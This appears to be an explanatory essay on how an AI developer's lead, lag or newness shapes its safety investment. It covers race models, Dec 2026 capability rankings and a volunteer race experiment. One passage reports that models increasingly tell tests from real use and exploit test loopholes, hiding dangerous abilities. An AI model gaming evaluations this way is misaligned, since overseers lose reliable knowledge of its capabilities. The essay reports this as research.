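# How competitive position shapes an AI developer's willingness to invest in safety

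## The question and the terms it needs

Competitive position is a firm's standing against others that sell to the same customers. A firm can be ahead of its rivals, behind them, or too new to have a standing yet. Economists have studied how this standing affects safety in industries from trucking to medicine. The same question now arises for AI developers, who may spend more or less on safety because they are ahead, behind or new. Either effect is plausible. A firm with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, but it may have won that lead by being fast. A firm that trails has a motive to skimp on safety, and it can also wait for the leader to discover the hazards.

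Parcel couriers in a town where customers care mostly about speed can illustrate these terms. The leader is the firm whose product is best on the measure the market rewards, here the fastest courier. A follower is an established firm that is behind the leader and trying to catch up, such as a courier that has served the town for twenty years, delivers a day later and is buying vans to get faster. An entrant is a firm new to the market, usually small and without a record, such as two brothers who bought a used van last month. Safety investment is whatever a firm gives up to lower the chance of harm. For a courier, that means the price of new brakes and the parcels delayed while the van is in the garage.

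An AI developer that invests in safety gives up staff, computing power, testing time and sales. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds losses that are easier to overlook. A safer product may perform worse, as a self-driving car does if its maker caps its speed, and a company may decide not to build a profitable product at all. Much of what the developer gives up is time, which is why the choice between releasing sooner and spending longer on reducing risk is called the safety-speed trade-off.

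### Rank, rivals and money

A firm's rank, the number of its rivals and its financial health are easy to confuse. A courier company can be first of two or first of ten, and it can be first while behind on its loan payments.

Studies often mix these facts because they tend to change at the same time. When the two brothers start work, the town has one more competitor, the new firm has no experience, and every courier's profits shrink once prices fall. If crashes rise the following year, a researcher who has counted only the couriers will blame competition, though the cause may be the brothers' inexperience, or worn tyres that an older firm could no longer afford to replace. This matters because driver training would help with inexperience but not with worn tyres.

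Comparisons between old and new firms can also reflect a selection effect, which is a difference between groups that comes from which firms are in each group and not from their competitive position. If careless couriers go bankrupt within two years, ten-year-old couriers will look safer than newcomers even if no firm ever changed its habits. Researchers usually separate selection from the effect of position by following the same firms over time.

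### Why position could matter

A firm known to have caused harm loses customers, and those it keeps may pay less. Its reputation at stake is what it stands to lose in this way. This grows with the sales it expects to make, so a leader has more reason for care than a firm with few customers. An entrant has little reputation at stake, though it may need a clean record before anyone will buy from it. These incentives depend on customers finding out about the harm. Askell and colleagues observe that passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and they expect buyers of complex AI systems to be no better at judging what they buy. They also cite work by Rhee and Haunschild suggesting that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is less simple than the theory implies.

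Financial slack is profit or cash that lets a firm spend on safety without risking its survival. Safety work costs money now and prevents accidents later, so a firm that may miss its next payroll has little reason to spend on preventing an accident three years away. Leaders often have more slack than followers, but slack is separate from competitive position because a firm that trails badly in one market can draw on large profits from another.

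A first-mover advantage is the extra profit a firm earns from being first to market or first to a result. Askell and colleagues name the usual sources: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. The larger this advantage, the more a firm risks by spending another month on testing, because a rival may get there first. If each firm cuts back its safety work because the others do, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which all end up less safe than they would choose together.

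Going second also has advantages. A later firm can free ride, which means benefiting from something another firm paid for. It learns from the front-runner's research, sees what customers want and finds out how regulators react. Askell and colleagues concede that these benefits may outweigh the gains from being first, in AI as elsewhere, and that a race to the bottom would then be less likely. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic case. All three authors worked at OpenAI, one of the companies their argument concerns, and they reason from economic theory, not from data on how AI companies behave.

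How the value of being first affects a leader depends on how close the next firm is. In a note, the paper cites Breitmoser and co-authors' model of races with no finishing line. The wider the gap to second place, the less reason the leader has to trade safety for speed. Formal models of technology races examine this gap in detail. The term "leader" covers two quite different situations, being far ahead and being ahead by a week.

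The last reason is externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the firm that causes them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Brake failures would have endangered drivers, who could respond by buying another make, but also pedestrians, who were not Volkswagen's customers. When harm falls on people who are not customers, the firm does not bear the full cost through lost sales or lower prices, so it tends to spend too little on preventing that harm.

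An accident at one firm can lead to regulation of the whole industry, and the firm with the largest sales probably has the most to lose from that. A small rival can cause the same accident but bear only a small share of the consequences.

### Firms that cannot pay

Courts exist partly to make firms pay for the harm they do to strangers. If victims can sue, that harm becomes an expense like any other. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and limited liability protects its owners' private wealth from its debts. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

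Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening this year and would do $100 million of damage, so the expected damage is $1 million. A precaution that removes the risk for $300,000 is worth buying, and a company with $500 million in assets will buy it if it expects to pay for the damage. A company with $10 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $100,000. On these figures alone, the precaution would cost the company more than it saves, and its managers could decide against it without being callous. If the accident happened, other people would bear the remaining $90 million of damage.

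Debt has a similar effect on large firms. If a company owns $500 million and owes $490 million, its shareholders have $10 million at risk, and any accident losses beyond that fall on its lenders and the victims. Compulsory insurance can restore some of the lost incentive if the insurer charges careless firms more. The difference between rich and poor firms shrinks again when a harm is so large that even the richest would leave most of the damage unpaid. Some of the dangers people fear from advanced AI are this large.

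### What researchers can measure

Willingness to invest in safety is internal to a firm, and outsiders mostly see its results. Crashes matter most to the public, but a single firm may have very few, and their number depends on how far its vehicles travel, on which roads and in what weather. Recalls are ambiguous because a carmaker that issues one has sold a defective part but has also acted on the defect, when a worse company might have kept quiet. Violations of safety rules are more frequent than crashes and so easier to count, though the count rises with the number of inspections.

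Testing time and spending measure willingness more directly, because the firm chooses them. But companies seldom publish comparable figures for either, and a long test can still be poor.

Outcomes are most misleading about a firm's willingness to invest in safety when the firm is new. The two brothers may be willing enough to check their van every morning and drive slowly, and still crash because neither has learned how a full load behaves on a wet hill. Researchers use the term "safety learning curve" for the fall in accidents and violations as a new firm gains experience, and a bad first year may reflect that curve more than any decision to save money. An old firm, by contrast, can cut maintenance and stay safe for some time because its fleet is still in good condition.

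Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that it had become harder to test AI models reliably for safety before release. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. A developer presumably needs more time than before to learn the same amount about its model, and a delay hurts a developer more when it has a close rival. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a set of rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But Bengio and colleagues add that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary. Where that holds, the developer largely decides how long to test, and competitive pressure can directly affect that decision.

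### The AI developers in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the top of independent capability rankings. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly fit this definition. A second-tier developer builds large general models that trail the best by a few months or more. Examples include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Amazon, which is second-tier only in the market for these models.

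The scores below come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Developer | Model | Score | Date of score (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 17 November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 17 November |
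| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 27 October |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 27 October |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 27 October |

The company in first place on the index can change within days. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic led with an earlier model, one point ahead of OpenAI. The next day Google took the lead with a model that only selected users could try (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was first again and OpenAI was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A safety programme takes far longer than that to build or dismantle, so it would be a mistake to explain one by which company was first in a given fortnight. Each of these three companies has close rivals, and that changes less than their ranking does.

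The order also depends on the measure. On the website Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and vote. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that in the week of 9 to 15 November, Google held the first two places, Meta the third and Anthropic the next five. OpenAI had no model in the top eight. Meta is a borderline case because it ranked near the top in the user vote but scored 50 points or below on the Intelligence Index in late October, when the leader had 58.

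Many second-tier developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag behind the frontier as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best from an American company, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until the next release; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is greater.

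The gap may also be greater than it appears on public tests, because developers can train on published questions, on purpose or by accident. Private questions are a stricter check. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October so that most of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Amazon's (2026) published results for Ergo follow the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71. On coding tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65 and Opus scored 85.

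Three months is a reasonable estimate of how far the best open-weight model lags on a broad public measure, though it probably understates the gap. Amazon is about six months behind on that measure but is one of the richest companies in the world, so at least one second-tier developer ranks low without being short of money.

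## What models of a technology race predict for the firm ahead and the firm behind

A three-month lead may be enough for a careful company or far too little, depending on how long the careful work takes. Economists and political scientists have built models of technology races to make that relationship precise. They represent companies as a few players, each seeking the best result for itself, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The models show which assumptions lead to which predictions, but not how much any real developer spends on safety. Small changes in the assumptions can change the predicted behavior of the firm behind from cautious to reckless.

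### How the gap limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, representing its skill and resources, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in a disaster that ruins everyone.

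A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies that do not dislike each other can still have high enmity if the winner takes the whole market. Their enmity is low if the loser can still run a viable business.

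Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s, which is the probability that its AI works. A follower that accepts defeat gets 1 − e if the leader's AI works and nothing if it fails, for an average of (1 − e)s. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it an average of about s − D. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently when s is greater than D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses D/e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

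With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three times in four. A lead of 0.6 raises its safety to 0.75 and cuts the chance of disaster to one in four. The leader cannot do better in the closer race. If it raised its safety to 0.30, the follower would overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.10, because winning that way has an expected payoff of almost 0.10, compared with 0.06 for accepting defeat.

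A lead of D = 1 equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would delay a product by a year, a three-month lead is a D of 0.25, and the leader's safety at e = 0.8 is about 0.31. If full precautions take only three months, the same lead is a D of 1 and the leader can be completely safe, so in this model quicker safety work has the same effect as a longer lead.

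The follower chooses a lower safety level than the leader. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of work published the following year, gives the follower's level as (1 − e)D/e, where D is the size of the lead. With e at 0.8, the follower's level is 0.05 when the lead is 0.2 and 0.15 when the lead is 0.6. Because the follower loses the race, its carelessness never causes the disaster, but it does stop the leader from being more careful. An outsider who saw only the leader's product fail would blame the leader, although the pressure came from the follower.

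Anything that makes losing less painful relieves this pressure. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous AI profit to good causes. Suppose firms pledge half the prize and regard donating a sum as 40% as bad as losing it in a disaster. Their formula then reduces enmity from 0.8 to 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.4, even though no firm's rank has changed. The promise only works if firms believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

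### When a follower gives up and when it gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause harm, and the stronger team always wins in equilibrium. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. The paper, a preliminary draft, models states competing for a military or political advantage, but the same reasoning applies to companies wherever one prize dominates the market.

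The race runs over many periods. Each player has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and may move up a level at the end of each period. In every period, it decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it knows enough, it can instead use a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level of knowledge, the technology is safe. Waiting therefore makes a player safer, but it also gives its rival time to win.

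A follower far behind waits to deploy, because its technology would probably fail and it has little to gain. A follower that would find the other side's victory tolerable also waits. The race is fairly safe while such a follower stays behind, but it becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up, because both players then have technology worth deploying.

The result reverses for a capable follower facing a hostile rival. Its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning, and losing would be very harmful to it, so it deploys before it understands what it has built. In one of the paper's examples, a player causes a disaster 11% of the time if it uses the most powerful version it can build, and 1% of the time if it stays one step below that limit. While the follower is behind, it can compete only by using its most powerful version. Once it catches up, it can deploy something equally capable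 with a 1% risk of disaster, and the overall danger falls.

Hostility and capability partly make up for each other here, so a more hostile follower will gamble even with weaker technology. But a follower will not gamble if it has no real chance of success, however bitter the rivalry, or if it barely minds losing, however good its chances.

The leader may respond to a reckless follower by taking more risk, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster that harms both. That motive disappears when a disaster harms only the player that causes it. Stafford and colleagues checked this case and found that followers still gamble under similar conditions, because the prize alone is enough to motivate them.

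This conclusion conflicts with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a narrower gap always means less safety. The two differ because the follower in the older model simply gets closer, while in the newer one it also learns to do safely what it previously had to do dangerously. The older model seems the better guide if a second-tier AI developer catches up by copying a rival's results without learning how the system fails, and the newer one if it catches up through research that also teaches it to control the system.

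### How safer technology can raise the risk

Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. Economists call this mechanism risk compensation, and it also explains why a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

In one example, the players are only mildly hostile (e = 0.3), and their choices depend on the chance of disaster each time someone deploys the most powerful version of the technology available. If that chance is above about 20%, neither player deploys while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the follower catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower still waits, but both players would use their most powerful version once tied. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

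When the model is run with the paper's own numbers, making each deployment safer can make the race as a whole much more dangerous. If the risk per deployment is 21%, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. That chance rises to about 9% when the risk per deployment falls to 18%, and to about 17% when it falls to 16%. Further reductions then help, because the players are already taking the most dangerous option available, but even at 5% per deployment the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 21%.

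These figures optimistically assume that the players settle on the safest equilibrium available to them. The effect also occurs only if the players would otherwise have shown some restraint. Between bitter rivals who would deploy anyway, safer technology simply reduces the danger. The effect makes safety spending less reliable evidence of an AI developer's caution, because a company might spend heavily on safety research in order to release something it would otherwise have held back.

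### When firms do not know each other's strength

In the models so far, each player knows exactly how strong the other is. AI companies know their rivals' released models well but know little about their unreleased ones. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and e = 0.8, each team then sets its safety at its own capability divided by 1.8, regardless of its actual lead.

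A leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it knows the rival is just behind, at 0.85, it lowers its safety level to about 0.06. If it knows the rival is far behind, at 0.2, it raises its safety level to 0.875. Knowing a rival's capability therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. A weak team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities takes large risks even when no rival is close to it.

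Which effect is larger on average depends partly on how much luck affects who wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace the rule that the highest score always wins with a probability of winning. They call a race decisive when a small advantage in score nearly guarantees victory. At zero decisiveness, the outcome is a coin toss. With their formula, a score advantage of 0.2 wins 73% of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and 95% at 15.

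More decisive races are usually more dangerous because players gain more by cutting corners on safety. When capabilities are public, players who are far apart compete less hard, and Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one example with strong enmity in their 2022 draft, the turning point is a decisiveness of about 6. They suggest that a race is decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, because everyone then knows how resources turn into results. If AI progress comes mostly from larger versions of familiar systems, public rankings may do harm by showing close rivals how close they are. The rankings probably help if progress depends on new ideas.

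Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow the loser's safety to matter, since an AI system can cause harm even if its developer comes second. When the danger depends on both players' precautions, each bears the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both free ride and invest less in safety. The weaker player is also the one that tends to cut corners, so the race becomes more dangerous the more that player's precautions matter.

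### The number of firms

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities chooses its safety level based only on the closest rival, whether it has one rival or nine. That level is D/e, where D is the gap between the two and e is the enmity between teams. Extra teams still raise the danger because they make it likelier that one is close behind. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and e is 0.8, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap between first and second from 0.27 to 0.13 and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. A study that counted rivals without measuring the gap would find that competition reduces safety but would not show why.

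When teams know only their own capability, adding competitors can make the race safer, because weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. This happens only where capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

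In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the market is below a critical size. Firms still race when the market is larger, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

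A firm may race to build AGI even when it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if a rival builds it instead. In an invented example, AGI is worth 50 to the winner if there is no catastrophe, but has a 40% chance of causing one that costs every firm 100. A firm that wins expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. If it stays out and a rival builds the same system, it expects −40. Every firm would get zero if nobody built AGI, but no firm can bring that about alone.

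A firm suffers the shared catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, so fear of catastrophe does not restrain either firm. A large enough penalty that falls only on the firm responsible would. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 75 before a firm preferred to let its rival go ahead. *The Suicide Region* (2025) derives a threshold of this kind and concludes that the race stops only if firms bear the cost of ruin themselves. Limited liability would weaken such a penalty, and a true catastrophe might leave no court able to enforce it.

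In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving carefully, its rivals have less reason to hurry and should slow down too. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical market size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have money for both speed and safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous.

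### Who should receive cheaper computing power

Governments can influence a race through the price of computing power. According to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Jensen et al. (2023) are among those who have modelled such prices together with safety subsidies. The models above lead to different conclusions about which firms should get cheap computing power.

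If Armstrong and colleagues are right, help should go to the leader, because a wider gap lets it be more careful, and helping the firm in second place does the most damage. Stafford and colleagues have a reason to help a capable follower that is about to gamble, since access to powerful hardware may have some of the same effects as knowledge does in their model. Helping either firm would reduce the risk in that case, because the follower could compete without recklessness or the leader could get so far ahead that the follower gave up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as advice, and think it may be better to reduce the hostility between the competitors. For Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the number of firms matters most, and Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

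A subsidy based on the wrong model could reduce safety. Subsidizing computing power for small developers is popular as a way to keep markets open, but two of these three models give reasons to worry about its effect on safety.

### Releasing first or waiting to learn

A firm also chooses when to release a product, and by waiting it may learn from a rival's release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two equal firms over two periods. Each can release its AI in the first period, or spend that period testing and decide in the second whether to release. A safe product earns a profit, but if a product is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm it causes and then withdraws it. Tests catch only some unsafe products, while a release shows everyone whether the product is safe. The two products are similar, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be.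 A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half the market afterwards, and that extra share is the first-mover advantage.

In this setting, a race to the bottom means that both firms release in the first period even though their combined profit would be highest if neither did. The following example uses the paper's formulas with invented numbers. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe product would cost its firm 4.5 times the profit a safe product earns in one period as a monopoly. Tests are perfect, the products are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.5), and the first mover keeps 70% of the market. The table shows one firm's expected earnings as multiples of that one-period monopoly profit.

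| | The rival releases early | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The firm releases early | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| The firm waits | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Releasing early earns a firm more whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release early and earn 0.39, although they would have earned 0.44 if both had waited and tested. If the first mover keeps only 60% of the market, each firm prefers to match its rival. Two cautious firms can then stay cautious, but a rumour that one is about to release may be enough to make both release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps 55%, both firms wait.

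When tests are perfect, greater similarity between the products makes the race more likely. If both products turn out safe, both firms will be in the market later, and a head start is worth more against a competitor that survives.

When tests are weak, similarity can have the opposite effect, because a rival's release is then the best test available. In one example, each product has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product costs three times the profit. Tests catch half the unsafe products, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. If one firm releases early and the other waits, the first mover's expected payoff is 0.19 and the follower's is 0.32. The follower is careful because the first mover takes the risk of finding out whether the products are safe. Both firms would still rather someone went first, since they would earn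 almost nothing if both relied on weak tests.

Choi and colleagues find three regimes as the chance of an unsafe product increases, for a given first-mover advantage. At low levels of danger, the firms race to the bottom, releasing when they should wait because the danger is not great enough to deter them. At intermediate levels, they release less in the first period than would be best for them jointly, because each hopes to learn from the other. At high levels, neither firm releases in the first period, and competition has no effect.

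The firms' joint profit is a poor guide to the public interest when most of the harm falls on outsiders. If that harm is large, society usually does best when neither firm releases early, so a delay that seems excessive to shareholders may benefit everyone else. A monopoly also releases too early if it pays for too small a share of the harm. In the model, when customers gain as much from a safe product as the monopoly does, its incentives match society's only if it pays for half the damage.

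This argument depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it fails for an open-weight model, because copies remain on other people's computers after the developer tries to withdraw it. It also fails for any accident so severe that there is no second period in which to withdraw the product.

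### Firms that can watch and answer each other

Most of these models treat the race as a single contest, in which a promise to hold back gives rivals little assurance. Companies that compete again every few months can punish a broken promise by speeding up in turn. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises and both face the same risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises their results as showing that endless racing can persist when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace.

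The last result suggests that public rankings, which are dangerous in a single decisive race, can help in a repeated one. Seeing a close rival gives a firm a reason to cut corners, but when the race is repeated, it also lets each firm check that the other is holding back. How AI developers respond depends largely on whether they expect many more rounds. A company that thinks the next model will settle the competition has little reason to fear what its rival will do afterwards, and would behave as Armstrong and colleagues predict.

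Few of these models treat entrants separately, so the entries for entrants in the table below are based on what each model implies for a weak or late player. All of the models leave out customers who will pay more for a safer product, such as the business customers in another recent model. Their predictions about followers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about whether a weaker firm can still win, whether its own product can cause the harm, and whether it can learn by waiting.

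| Model | Leader | Follower | Entrant | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known | Safer the wider its lead | Less safe than the leader, and a limit on the leader's safety | No effect unless it comes close behind the leader | The highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Stafford and colleagues | Often restrained, but takes more risk if the follower is reckless | Waits if weak or not very hostile; gambles if capable and hostile | Waits if its technology is too weak to win | Inferior technology can win, and knowledge makes deployment safer |
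| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Cuts safety when it knows a rival is close | Eases off when it knows it is far behind | Takes large risks if weak and unable to see its rivals | Luck affects who wins, and firms may not know each other's strength |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More speed and less safety as firms multiply | The same | Its arrival pushes the whole industry towards speed | A catastrophe hits every firm, whoever causes it |
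| Choi and colleagues | Releases early if being first is valuable enough | Also releases early, or waits and learns from the leader | Gets a smaller share if late, but knows more about the danger | Release reveals danger, and firms can withdraw a product |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Can hold back if the risk is high and its rival's progress is visible | The same | No prediction | Firms respond to each other repeatedly |

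## An AI race played by volunteers in an experiment

Models of technology races can predict that the trailing firm will give up, wait or gamble, depending on their assumptions. An experiment can show what people do in that position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The volunteers in each pair played companies competing for "technological supremacy".

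### The rules of the race

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

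Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize, since a race lasted only nine rounds on average.

Unsafe development carried the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only the winner could suffer a setback, unless the race ended in a tie, in which case either player could. The loser kept their round payments however often they had chosen Unsafe.

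In the 90% version, this rule could give the loser a higher expected score than the winner. Two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. If one of them instead chose Safe only in the first round, that player would finish half a step behind. The loser would then face no risk of a setback and could expect about 17 points, compared with about 12 for the winner.

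### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices. To measure this appetite, they had each player pick one of six coin-toss gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

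Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average in both versions, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of players' averages, but not in the regressions, which adjust for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. Because the three versions ran at different times, the groups also differed. South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

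The size of the risk therefore had surprisingly little effect. This casts doubt on the idea that a large enough penalty on the responsible firm would stop a race, although players in this game could escape the penalty by losing.

### Responses to the rival and to a lead

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns in the players' choices. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards.

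The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. If a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of the player choosing Unsafe in the next round by 1.83 (a coefficient of 0.607). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either would then choose Unsafe 65% of the time. In a second regression, of the type the researchers had preregistered, each pair has its own baseline level of risk. The multiplier then falls to 1.33 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent response may come from pairs that started playing riskily early on and continued.

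The evidence about position is weaker. Each step a player was ahead multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.74 (a coefficient of −0.296), which would lower an even chance to 43%. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. It applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In other cases, the effect of a lead is the sum of the relevant coefficients.

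| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | One more step of lead multiplies the odds of Unsafe by |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.23 |

A lead seems to make players more cautious if they have just chosen Safe, but not if they have just chosen Unsafe. This is probably because of how players get ahead. Everyone advances at least one step per round, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so a player who is one step ahead must have chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival. Some leaders take risks only until they are ahead and then protect their position, while others like taking risks and continue to do so. A player who is ahead and has just chosen Unsafe again is more likely to be someone who likes taking risks.

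For the same reason, the winner of each pair had always played Unsafe more often than the loser. Fernández Domingos and Han present this as a tendency in the data, but it follows from the rules. When they estimated a single effect of position for all situations, being ahead no longer appeared to make players choose Unsafe less often. The title of their paper uses the word "drive" for the effect of falling behind on unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

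Even where trailing players did take more risks, the reason may have been the game's payment rules rather than fear of losing. Unlike a real company in second place, they could collect the higher payment for Unsafe choices and would face a setback only if they caught up.

Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, with 1.34 times the odds of other players. The ratio fell to 1.24 when the regression included the rival's moves and the players' positions, and was no longer significant at the usual level. These players may choose Unsafe out of habit, or their first move may provoke a response from the rival that keeps the race risky.

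A player who always chooses Safe is easy to beat in this game. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a rival can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once, with only a 10% chance of a setback. That rival can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they examine is for both players to start with Safe and then copy the other's last move.

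### Who takes the most risk in a larger contest

A race between two players has no middle position, but sporting contests have many ranks, and some let researchers observe risk directly. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters announce a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight scores higher if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail, so the announced weight shows how much risk the lifter is taking. They compared the weights that the same athlete announced at different ranks within the same competition, which removes the effect of lasting differences in strength and temperament between athletes.

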